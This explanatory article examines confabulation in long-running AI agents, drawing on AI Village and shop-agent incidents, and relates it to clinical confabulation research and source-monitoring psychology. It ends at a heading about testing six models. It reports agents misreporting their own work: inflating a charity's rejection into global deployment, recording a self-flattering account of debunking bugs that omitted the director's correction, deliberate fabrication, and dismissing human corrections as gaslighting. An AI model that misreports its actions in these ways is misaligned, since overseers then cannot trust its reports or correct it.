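# Confabulation by long-running AI agents about their own situation: how to recognise, trace, detect and prevent it

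## What it means for an agent to invent facts about its own situation

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like send email, run programs, click through websites or order stock for a shop. Some agents now work for days or weeks with little human direction. They sometimes state things about their own situation that were never true, such as that they have a colleague who does not exist or a budget nobody granted, and then act on them. Neurologists and psychiatrists call something similar in certain patients with memory disorders "confabulation", and several researchers have applied the word to machines.

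In the AI Village, a public project of the research group AI Digest, agents from several companies each get a computer and share a group chat. During an online chess tournament the agents held in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro seemed to hallucinate that a human was operating its computer, and that this human was getting slow and needed coffee, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The agent asked for the coffee. AI Digest's timeline of the event, *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, quotes the agent's explanation: "The machine is fine; the operator was clumsy." No human was operating the computer; the agents made their own clicks, often in the wrong place. The timeline, which another language model wrote, treats the human helper as real.

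### How a long-horizon agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text (and images, if it uses a screen) and produces more text. It retains nothing between calls. It looks like a continuous worker because of the harness, the software that passes it messages, runs its tools and stores its notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting, and finds that the harness often limits how long a task the two can finish together. In ordinary usage, "agent" can also include the harness. The survey defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it, so a long-horizon agent is one that carries out a great many.

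The AI Village runs its agents in a loop, which Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes from outside observation:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains who the agent is, which tools it has, its current goal, recent chat, its memory file and a limited history of what it has done on its computer.
2. The model reasons about what to do and writes out a single action, such as a click or a chat message.
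3. The harness carries out the action, and the result goes into the next prompt.
4. After 40 actions the agent has to consolidate. It decides which decisions and changes to add to its memory file.
5. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and carries on with the shorter version, which opens the next session.

The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The window holds one long sequence, divided by role labels that mark each passage as coming from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, a tool or the model itself. The model has only these labels, style and content to distinguish a customer's order from its own earlier reasoning. Because a model works by continuing text, it can also write a passage that looks like someone else's turn.

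Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have an enormous context window and still start every session blank. Agents that run for weeks therefore need a memory store, which keeps notes or extracted facts outside the window until the harness or the agent reads them back. Anthropic gave note-taking tools to its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the window. Claudius later discussed restocking with an imaginary "Sarah". AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a profile of one Village agent, reports 197,111 computer actions in 1,166 active hours. With a memory consolidation every 40 actions, that agent would have rewritten its record of the past nearly 5,000 times.

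So an agent has to learn what it did last week from written records, most of which it wrote itself. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, wrote in a note about reading its own memory the next day, "I will act as though the compression is lossless." But the compression loses information. Kozobarich observes that within a session, agents often notice a mismatch between what they see and what they think they did, and check their action logs. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and any doubt about it has been lost. The subtitle of *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes the result as hearsay turned into confident facts.

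Confabulation can start with something as small as a placeholder. OpenAI's model o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suspected that after some rounds of compression, o3's memory would keep the name but lose the fact that o3 had made it up. A check across the Village's agents supported this suspicion, as o3 invented placeholder data and later took it for real far more than the others did.

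A better record on disk does not help unless the agent reads it. Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, wrote an attendance policy for its human staff and then lost track of it for months while one worker kept arriving late. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Andon Labs had to ask Luna to search its memory for the rules. Luna had only forgotten its policy, but when a rule is missing, a model that continues text can also make up one that fits.

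### The three parts of an agent's situation

An agent's situation consists of its environment and resources, the people it deals with, and what it has done and been told. Agents have invented facts about all of these.

Invented facts about the environment are the easiest to picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro once reported a chat icon on its computer's toolbar that did not exist, and when it clicked on the spot, the calculator opened. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, the incident became known as the "chat-to-calculator bug". The agent also reported receiving messages through the imaginary icon, while using the real chat to tell its colleagues that it could not reach them.

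The best-known invention about contacts dates from spring 2025, when the Village's agents were trying to gather 100 people for a live story event. They came to rely on a list of 93 contacts that they had supposedly compiled. Tekofsky traces the list to o3 and reports that the other agents agreed with its claim one after another, losing more than eight hours each. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, another timeline written by a model, adds that the agents searched their shared drive for the file and that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) for files that were not there. The agents also believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. The Village's director, whose message the timeline quotes directly, told them that there had been no responses: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it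 to your memory".

Agents can also invent facts about their own history. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the agents convince themselves that the Village's staff had not spoken to them in two months. Such inventions can be partly true and hard to spot. After the director explained that most of the "bugs" the agents kept reporting were their own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro asked a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs through rigorous testing, and did not mention the director.

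These cases don't establish how often agents invent facts about their situation. The Village runs one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs. Newer models also do better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not invented phones or budgets for itself, as o3 had. But the problem did not end with the 2025 models. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), describes how the café agent Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back.

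### What counts as confabulation

A confabulation is a false statement about one's past, present or plans, or an action that assumes something false about them, produced without intent to deceive. The definition includes actions because an agent may act on an invented fact without ever stating it. An agent that spends an afternoon searching for a nonexistent contact list is treating the list as real just as much as an agent that says it exists. A confabulation is provoked if it responds to a question or a demand for information, and spontaneous if nothing prompted it. Clinicians draw this distinction more strictly.

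"Hallucination" is the wider term. People apply it to almost any fluent falsehood from a language model, including a wrong date for a battle or a citation to a book that doesn't exist. The same mechanism may well produce the wrong date and the imaginary colleague, but a reader can look up the date in an encyclopedia, while only the agent's own logs, inbox and files can show whether it emailed a supplier on Monday. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) makes the same distinction for a related problem. It had a model write a person's autobiography and checked each scene against the documented record of that person's life. For 96.7% of the days it described, the model produced scenes that the record didn't support. The paper calls this confabulation, but it falls outside the definition above because the model was writing about somebody else's life.

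An honest mistake is a false statement that follows reasonably from bad input. Claude Opus 4.1 began with one in the Village. It had built a web tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents offered it to charities. Heifer International declined, in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the group that the charity had "validated" the tool, and Opus 4.1 repeated this. Tekofsky finds the repetition understandable, since Opus 4.1 had no reason to expect a colleague to be wrong. However, Opus 4.1 did have the rejection in its own memory file, right beside Sonnet 4.5's claim. Over dozens of emails, it exaggerated the claim until it wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". This was no longer an honest mistake, because no input had suggested it.

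The bad input may be a note that the agent wrote to itself in an earlier session. In that case the earlier session confabulated, and the session that reads the note makes an honest mistake by trusting it. A reviewer who stops at the first plausible source will blame the wrong step and probably fix the wrong one too.

Lying requires intent to deceive, but journalists and users often say an agent "lied" when their only evidence is a false statement. NBC News, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, wrote that Luna "lied about its own actions" on a phone call in which it described a tea order. The words on a call cannot show whether the agent had any representation of the truth. Records of an agent's reasoning sometimes provide better evidence. A review of 109,000 summaries of Village agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an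 intent to fabricate and then did so.

### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experience, and that their errors look much more like confabulation, in which a person supplies false narrative detail without recognising that it is false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* uses the word for a similar reason, having found "not random noise but coherent, confident first-person narrative". *Honest Lying* (2026) applies the term to the memories of reflexive agents, which write comments on their own failed attempts and reread them before trying again.

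Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". A model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting likely text, but "confabulation", they argue, suggests that errors are exceptions, as if the model normally remembered and only occasionally filled a gap. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth. Østergaard and Nielbo (2023), in *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*, object that "hallucination" is inaccurate and also stigmatises psychiatric patients. The objection about stigma could also be made to "confabulation", which is borrowed from descriptions of people with brain injuries.

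Hicks and his co-authors are right that no part of the model breaks when an agent invents a colleague. But their objection is strongest against a chatbot answering general questions, which has no past to misreport. An agent with a month of logs has a past, and its statements about that month may or may not match the record. Confabulation is defined by a mismatch with the record and the absence of intent to deceive, so it does not require a damaged part.

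Researchers already use the word "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) studies "self-confabulation", in which a model claims a human past to build rapport, such as having volunteered on a youth crisis line. When users described a real experience and asked the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented a life story on about 40% of turns, compared with roughly zero in conversations that did not invite such an exchange. The paper classes the behaviour as deception, on the grounds that a model has no autobiography and so any first-person past must be a fabrication. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with a real past, such as one that sent an email on Monday. Calling the behaviour deception also leaves out the lack of intent that distinguishes confabulation from lying.

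The clinical word "confabulation" is worth keeping mostly because existing research on human memory can help someone interpret a puzzling log. Clinicians have spent decades classifying false memories by what triggers them and by whether the patient acts on them, and psychologists have a detailed account of how people judge where a piece of information came from.

### What a reviewer has to settle

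Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent has been planning around a person nobody has heard of. Using the clinical categories and the psychology of sources, the reviewer first checks the logs to find which part of the agent's situation the claim concerns, whether a question prompted it, and at what step it first appears. If the claim seems to rest on a user's message or a tool's result, the reviewer checks whether any user or tool actually produced that text. The reviewer then considers whether the agent knew the claim was false, because deliberate fabrication calls for a different remedy.

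After that, the operator has to prepare for the next incident. This requires a way to catch invented facts while an agent is still running, and a way to keep them out of the memory store, where they outlive the session that produced them. Somebody also has to check the agent's existing beliefs against the environment and get it to drop the false ones. Telling the agent that a belief is false may not be enough. Kozobarich reports that Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and took it for gaslighting when humans told them it did not exist. The agents counted the many log entries about their search as evidence that the document existed.

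## How clinicians classify and explain confabulation

Doctors have long known patients who hold a false belief about where they are or what they have to do that day, and whom nobody can persuade otherwise. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an artery in her brain ruptured. She believed she was on the staff and kept walking out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. Both women kept these beliefs although everything around them showed that they were not at work.

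Clinicians have classified cases of confabulation for more than a century and have changed the names of the categories several times. This history matters to anyone who borrows the names, because the meanings of "provoked" and "spontaneous" vary between papers.

### From Korsakoff to four forms

In 1891, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the syndrome in malnourished alcoholics with severe memory loss. Such patients act on false ideas that mostly come from real habits, invent stories to justify their actions, and do not know the date or where they are.

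In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer, who studied heavy drinkers, divided confabulations into two kinds. "Momentary" confabulations were false recollections that came up in conversation, usually when a question exposed a gap in memory, so they were also called "confabulations out of embarrassment". "Fantastic" confabulations were dreamlike stories that could not have happened. The psychiatrist Berlyne kept both terms in 1972 and added that momentary confabulations were always provoked and consisted of true memories displaced in time. In 1987 Kopelman replaced "momentary" with "provoked" and "fantastic" with "spontaneous", as Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023) recount in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*.

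The new terms introduced a different criterion. "Fantastic" describes the content of a story, while "spontaneous" describes how it came about, so a patient can volunteer something ordinary or answer a question with something wild. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, complains that later authors confused the two criteria. They described spontaneous confabulations as grandiose and wide-ranging, and assumed that they were a more severe form of provoked ones.

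Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested that assumption in 16 patients with severe amnesia. They needed a definition of spontaneous confabulation that ward staff could apply. An examiner can never be sure that he did not provoke a statement, since even supervising a patient might be enough. So they adopted a criterion from Berlyne and counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator if he had ever acted on a confabulation. A man who says he is going to give a speech in parliament qualifies only if he acts on it, for example by packing his suitcase.

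Six patients met the criterion of acting on their confabulations. Two of them produced a normal number of false words when they recalled a word list, the measure of provoked confabulation. Three of the five patients who produced the most false words never acted on a false belief. These results suggest that acting on confabulations is not just the severe end of one disorder, because the patients who acted should then also have produced the most false words.

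Clinicians ordinarily call a confabulation "spontaneous" when the patient offers it unprompted, but Schnider's definition is stricter and requires that the patient act on it. He later added the word "behaviourally" to mark this stricter sense, and proposed four forms of confabulation in all. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) then examined these forms in 29 amnesic patients.

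Intrusions are the false words that people produce when they recall a list. One patient in the 1996 study, a 42-year-old woman whose brain was damaged when a car hit her, produced 37 intrusions during the test, while healthy people average one. Most of her intrusions came from other tests, some of which she had taken days earlier. But she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation.

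Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in answer to a question. Doctors report this form most often. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, gives the example of Henry, who had frontal brain damage and said correctly that he was married with four children. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, though it had been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. The paper calls the answer about four months a primary confabulation and the answer about adoption, which Henry gave to defend it, a secondary confabulation.

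Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation requires that patients act on their false beliefs and are also disoriented. The most severe case in the 1996 study was a 58-year-old woman who did not think she was in a hospital. She walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. She left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although they were all adults. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed. She produced no intrusions on the word list, and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list.

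Fantastic confabulations are rare, and Nahum and colleagues had only one patient who produced them. He was a 34-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he told stories about his missions as a spy. He said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before, with armed soldiers who tried to kill him. He mostly stayed in his bedroom. He sometimes tried to leave the unit but did not explain why, so the staff could not tell whether he was acting on the stories.

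Three of the four forms overlap, but the fourth, intrusions, was unrelated to the others. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulators gave about ten false answers to a questionnaire, compared with about five for the other amnesic patients. Yet one of them gave only one false answer, and another patient gave seven without acting on any. In rare cases, patients hardly speak but behave as if they were not in hospital. Nahum and colleagues say that these patients do not confabulate. They would count as confabulating under the definition in Dalla Barba and La Corte's (2015) *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, which covers actions as well as statements.

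### Asking questions and watching behaviour

The main test for provoked confabulation is the Confabulation Battery, developed by Gianfranco Dalla Barba. It has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 domains. Some domains cover the patient's own past, present orientation and plans, and others cover word meanings and public events. In two domains, the normal answer to each question is "I don't know". One such question asks what the patient did on 13 March 1985.

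The examiner has to know about the patient's life to mark the answers. One of Dalla Barba's patients, CA, told a doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, so she couldn't go to school and her mother called the doctor. The story sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know that CA was 67. Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he was waiting for a brain scan because he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story explained why MG was there.

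A questionnaire also misses confabulations that its questions don't cover. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a man in his fifties with Alzheimer's disease. He told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with her lover. Later he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. He answered all 165 questions on the Confabulation Battery correctly, although he was still confabulating spontaneously.

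This is a single patient, and he took the battery almost three years after his first visit. Provoked confabulations are more common early in Alzheimer's disease, so an earlier test might have found some. The case is compatible with the clinical impression, reported by Caetano and colleagues, that patients who confabulate on the battery tend to confabulate spontaneously as well. False answers on the battery are a reason to look for spontaneous confabulations, but a perfect score does not rule them out.

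Clinicians rely on reports from relatives and observations by staff to identify spontaneous confabulation, and researchers have turned such observations into ratings. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which nurses and doctors rated spontaneous confabulations in Alzheimer's patients and found them only occasionally. Patients who had more of them were also more confused about time. A newer scale, the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List-20, lets observers rate provoked and spontaneous confabulations together.

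Clinicians also test orientation directly. Nahum and colleagues used 20 questions about the person, the place, the date and the situation, including why the patient was in hospital and who was paying for the stay. Healthy people get at least 16 right. The behaviourally spontaneous confabulators averaged 9.3 and the other amnesic patients 16.6, and this score alone classified 93% of the patients correctly. That result is partly circular, because disorientation was already part of the definition of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation.

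### A test of which memories belong to the present

The psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions had really been a psychiatrist. What she had lost was the sense that this was over. Schnider and colleagues designed a picture test to isolate that loss. The original version ran as follows:

1. The patient sees 120 pictures, one at a time, for two seconds each. Eight of the pictures keep coming back, so that there are 40 repetitions, and the rest appear once. For each picture, the patient says whether it has already appeared in this run.
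2. About an hour passes.
3. The patient sees the same pictures in a different order, and a different eight keep coming back. The examiner asks the patient to forget the earlier test and again to report only repetitions within the present run.
4. The examiner counts hits (repetitions that the patient recognised) and false positives (pictures that the patient wrongly reported as repetitions) in each run.

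In the first run, a feeling of familiarity is enough to answer correctly, because only the repeated pictures are familiar. In the second run every picture is familiar, and the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from the last few minutes or from an hour ago. The score, called temporal context confusion, measures how much worse the false positives get:

temporal context confusion = (false positives ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives ÷ hits in run 1)

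Suppose a patient recognises 30 repetitions in each run, with 3 false positives in the first and 18 in the second. The score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. Dividing by the hits corrects for patients who recognise few repetitions or tend to say yes when unsure.

In 1996 every spontaneous confabulator who took both runs scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy control. The other amnesic patients did no worse than the controls. But in the first run, the spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other patients, and some scored in the normal range. They had therefore stored the pictures but confused which run a picture belonged to.

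Schnider's group later used 0.3 as the dividing line. In the 2012 study, the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators averaged 0.52 (standard deviation 0.22) and the other amnesic patients 0.18 (standard deviation 0.16), but the groups overlapped. The man with the spy stories scored 0.57.

The test can miss the confusion in patients whose amnesia is so severe that they retain nothing from the first run. One patient was so wary in the second run that he denied that any picture was a repetition, and he showed his confusion only when the examiners told him that correct recognitions counted too. In some studies that selected patients by the cause of their brain damage, without matching them for the severity of their amnesia, the score did not predict confabulation well.

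### Reality filtering and the sense of time

Schnider explains these results by a process he calls orbitofrontal reality filtering. According to Schnider, the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes) signals when a memory or thought does not concern the present. It does this within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person has consciously recognised the content. Without the signal, every thought seems to concern the present. The thought is also stored in memory again in that form, so a patient may later recall something he only talked about as something that happened.

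Schnider proposes that the brain got this filter from a much older ability to stop expecting something that no longer comes. Nahum and colleagues tested that ability by showing patients two faces on a screen and asking them to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. After several correct choices the disk failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulators went on choosing the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. The psychiatrist behaved in the same way on the ward, where she went on expecting patients she never found.

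Several kinds of evidence support the theory. When patients with this syndrome have a limited area of damage, it is in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex or in regions directly connected to it. Healthy people activate the same area during the second run of the picture test. As patients recover and stop confabulating, their scores return to normal. But only a minority of people with the typical damage ever confuse reality for long, and Schnider does not know why. His own group also produced most of the evidence. He applies the theory only to confabulations that patients act on and that occur with disorientation, and only a fairly small share of patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter.

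Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that the brain could check a memory such as "last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in a fifth of a second. They add that Schnider's experiments span at most 30 minutes, by their count, while patients confabulate about events from much longer ago. Schnider could reply that the filter checks only whether the thought of the dinner concerns the present, not whether the dinner took place. The objection about time spans is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that mixing up two runs of pictures is the same failure as mixing up two decades of a life.

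Their own theory starts from the content of confabulations. Most describe ordinary habits. For example, a hospital patient asked about yesterday says that he went to work or had dinner at home as usual. Fewer than 5% of the confabulations that Dalla Barba's group collected were bizarre. The patients make the same kind of mistake about the past, the present and the future. One patient, MB, said that he was going to the shops after the test session to buy clothes, and tried to leave because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs. Yet such patients can usually answer questions about public events and say what medicine may achieve in the next ten years.

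Dalla Barba and La Corte conclude that confabulation disturbs "temporal consciousness", the experience of having a personal past, present and future. A healthy person who thinks about yesterday recalls particular events. In a confabulating patient, the traces of particular events are missing or out of reach, so the patient recalls habits, which repetition has made more durable, and experiences a habit as a single event. In an experiment from Dalla Barba's group that fits this explanation well, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once.

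This theory does not easily explain MG's invented friend, because nothing suggests that MG habitually took friends to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte allow that when no habit fits, the brain may supply the most plausible explanation of the situation. The theory also fits poorly with a case reported by Belli and colleagues, in which an older woman gave five false answers on the battery. Only two of the answers were habits. Three concerned her own past and two concerned general knowledge, although the theory predicts errors mainly in personal memory.

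The theory does make a falsifiable claim. Dalla Barba and La Corte place temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, a brain structure that forms new memories, and say that a patient whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides cannot confabulate. Schnider argues that even extensive damage there does not prevent confabulation, and cites the lawyer who searched for her files. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that the inflammation in her right hippocampus was only mild.

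### Gaps, wishes and failed checks

Many people first guess that patients make things up to cover gaps in their memory. This was also the official view for a long time. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual described confabulation as the recitation of imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory".

Schnider and colleagues reasoned that someone with a general urge to fill gaps should also answer questions about things that don't exist. They mixed 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 questions about invented things, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the patients, including two spontaneous confabulators, answered none. However, the groups were very small, and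 two other spontaneous confabulators answered more of them than any healthy person.

Results from the Confabulation Battery support the same conclusion. Patients who confabulate about yesterday usually say "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985. Both of Belli's patients gave the right response to all 30 unanswerable questions. But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, C, who confabulated more than usual on unanswerable questions about his own past, as had an earlier patient of the same researchers.

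These findings count against an indiscriminate urge to answer, but patients may still fill gaps where they feel they should know the answer. Healthy people can't say what they did on a random day in 1985 either, so a patient who admits ignorance may be applying an ordinary standard of what people should remember. Everyone is expected to know what they did yesterday, so a patient may fill a gap there. The 2012 study gives this some support, because patients who explained invented people and places also gave more false answers about their own lives. Nahum and colleagues concluded that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations, but they found no such link for the confabulations that patients act on.

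Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues argue that patients' wishes shape their confabulations. They found that confabulations tend to be pleasant, as if patients were improving on their situation. But patients also confabulate about dreadful things. One man in the 2012 study believed that his wife and daughter had just died and that he had to arrange the funeral, although both regularly visited him.

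Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material affects the filter itself. Nineteen healthy people did the picture test with neutral and pleasant photographs while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The signal that Schnider associates with filtering was equally strong for both. This is rather indirect evidence about wishes, since a pleasant photograph of a landscape doesn't show something a person wants to be true about his own life. Schnider accepts that the wish to fill a gap may influence what a false idea is about, even if a different fault makes the patient act on it.

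Other researchers attribute confabulation to the loss of executive functions, the abilities that let people plan, switch between tasks and hold back a response. In the 2012 study, the best single predictor of false answers was slowness on a task that requires switching back and forth between two sequences, which explained 70% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. The evidence is much weaker for patients who act on their confabulations. In 1996, Schnider and colleagues found no difference between these patients and equally amnesic patients on three standard executive tests. Patients who performed better at listing words beginning with a given letter even produced more intrusions, words they wrongly recalled as being on the list, presumably because they searched harder in a memory that held little.

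Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa narrow the executive explanation to retrieval. Some memories come to mind by themselves, while others require a deliberate search and then a check on the result. If damage removes the search and the check, the patient accepts the first idea that comes up. The theory also predicts errors outside personal memory, and Gilboa's group found that confabulating patients got more details wrong when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. However, some patients with extreme confusion about reality make no errors of general knowledge, which counts against the theory. Dalla Barba objects that a checker of memories would already have to know which memories are true, so the theory puts a little person inside the frontal lobe. Related theories hold that patients make errors in source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from.

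The explanations often account for different kinds of confabulation, so they compete less than their proponents sometimes suggest. Gap-filling and poor executive control fit many of the false answers patients give to questions, but neither explains why a woman packs a suitcase to go and feed a child who grew up long ago. The theories of reality filtering and a disturbed sense of time have better evidence for such cases, and they agree that these patients treat something from another time as if it belonged to the present.

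### What to look for in any speaker

A language model has no orbitofrontal cortex or hippocampus, so the anatomical parts of these theories do not apply to it. The clinical observations may still apply, because ward staff made most of them by listening to patients and watching what they did next.

It helps to check what came just before the false statement, because a direct question is only the most obvious trigger. Belli's older patient talked about journeys she had never made, mostly when she saw pictures of foreign cities. Her doctors called these confabulations spontaneous because nobody had asked her anything, but the pictures had clearly prompted them.

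Whether the speaker acts on the statement is separate from whether they volunteered it, so recording only one of these loses information. The man who thought his sister was stealing volunteered the claim but seems only to have worried about it. Acts can also be hard to see, because some consist of not doing something. El Haj and colleagues mention patients who skip a dose of medicine because they falsely remember having taken it, and who refuse to pay for something because they falsely remember having paid. Similarly, if an AI agent falsely believed it had already sent an email, the only sign would be that the email was not sent.

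Confabulations often reuse real material, so even a plainly false one is worth examining. The car accident patient took her false words from earlier tests. The man who was suspicious of his wife and sister had some grounds in both cases. His wife filed for divorce soon after he fell ill, and his sister looked after his house and probably moved things around. Finding the real material can show where the false belief started, but a checker who confirms one true detail may wrongly accept the rest.

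Finally, patients differ in how they respond to contradiction. They have a strong feeling of being right and resist being confronted with the truth, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, the report of a clinical trial. Some carry on as before, like the psychiatrist whose patients never turned up. Others produce a secondary confabulation, as Henry did with his adopted children. When doctors asked the woman with the imaginary journeys why she had no photographs of them, she gave a plausible reason.

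## How people and language models judge where information came from

People often know something without being sure how they know it. Someone may wonder whether he took his medicine this morning or only thought about taking it, or whether he read a story in a news magazine or a tabloid. Source monitoring is the psychological term for judging where a piece of information came from. Reality monitoring is the part that separates what a person perceived from what he generated himself. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model of reality monitoring in 1981. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended it to sources of every kind, so that it also covered judgments such as which of two people said something.

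According to the theory, the same process produces both correct and mistaken judgments. The theory can therefore explain how someone can remember something that never happened even when no part of their brain has failed. This makes it easier to apply to a language model than a theory about the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Memories without labels

According to the theory, a person who remembers something recalls some of its features and infers the source from them, rather than reading a stored label such as "seen", "dreamed" or "heard from Paul". These features include sights and sounds, the time and place, the meaning and emotion of the event, and traces of the mental work that went into it, which psychologists call cognitive operations. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and context than memories of imagined events, which usually contain more traces of the effort of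 imagining.

These are only average differences, and some dreams are more vivid than some memories of real events. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, describe two ways people handle this overlap. They make most judgments quickly, from the general feel of the memory. Sometimes they also make a slower check against other things they know. For example, a man may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recall that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to make the slower check when a mistake would matter.

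The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that change how an imagined event feels. In *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988), 24 students heard an assistant say some words and imagined others themselves. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in a third person's voice, and another in the assistant's voice. A few minutes later, the students took a surprise test in which they labelled each word as heard, imagined or new.

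All three groups were about 80% accurate at recognising which words had come up, but they differed in how well they knew where the words they recognised came from. Students who had imagined words in their own voice identified the origin correctly 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those who had used a third person's voice and 62% for those who had used the assistant's voice. Most of the extra errors were imagined words mistaken for heard ones. The last group said they had heard 44% of the words they had imagined, but mistook only 12% of the words they had heard for imagined ones.

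The students seem to have judged where a memory came from by how it sounded. If they had relied on a label stored with each memory, errors would have happened when a label got lost, and there is no reason why the voice in which someone imagined a word should make that more likely. Each group had only seven to nine people, but a second experiment, with 15 women and a recorded voice, gave a similar result (75% correct for words imagined in their own voice and 64% for words imagined in the speaker's).

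Remembering mental effort is also a clue that something was imagined. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, showed people whole symmetrical shapes and halves of shapes, and asked some of them to imagine the halves completed. Shapes whose left and right sides mirror each other are easier to complete than shapes whose top and bottom do. People who had imagined the easy completions later had more trouble than their controls in remembering whether they had seen a half or a whole, but people who had imagined the hard ones did not. An image formed without effort leaves little memory of having been imagined, so it is easier to mistake for something seen.

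Finke and colleagues add that a mixture of perception and imagination should be especially easy to mistake for perception alone. For example, people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. This fits the clinical observation that confabulations tend to reuse real material.

### Which way people err

When people confuse their own ideas with information from outside, they more often attribute their own ideas to an outside source than the reverse. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes complete and sometimes with the second word left for them to supply. Participants then said the pair aloud or thought it silently. Afterwards, they were more likely to say that they had been given a word they had supplied than to claim a given word as their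 own. This held whether the words were presented in speech or in writing, and whether participants had said them aloud or only thought them.

A possible reason is that people expect to remember making something up. If a word seems familiar but they don't remember thinking of it, they conclude that it must have come from someone else. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. This inference works well when people remember their own mental work, which they often do. *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (Raye and Johnson, 1980) found that speakers in a conversation were better than listeners at remembering who had said which word.

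Garrison and colleagues suggest that the same kind of failure could produce confabulation. A patient might retrieve a real memory with too little information about its source and think it is about the present, as Schnider's patients did. Or he might mistake something he is imagining for something that is happening, which could produce the more fantastic stories.

### A word test for six language models

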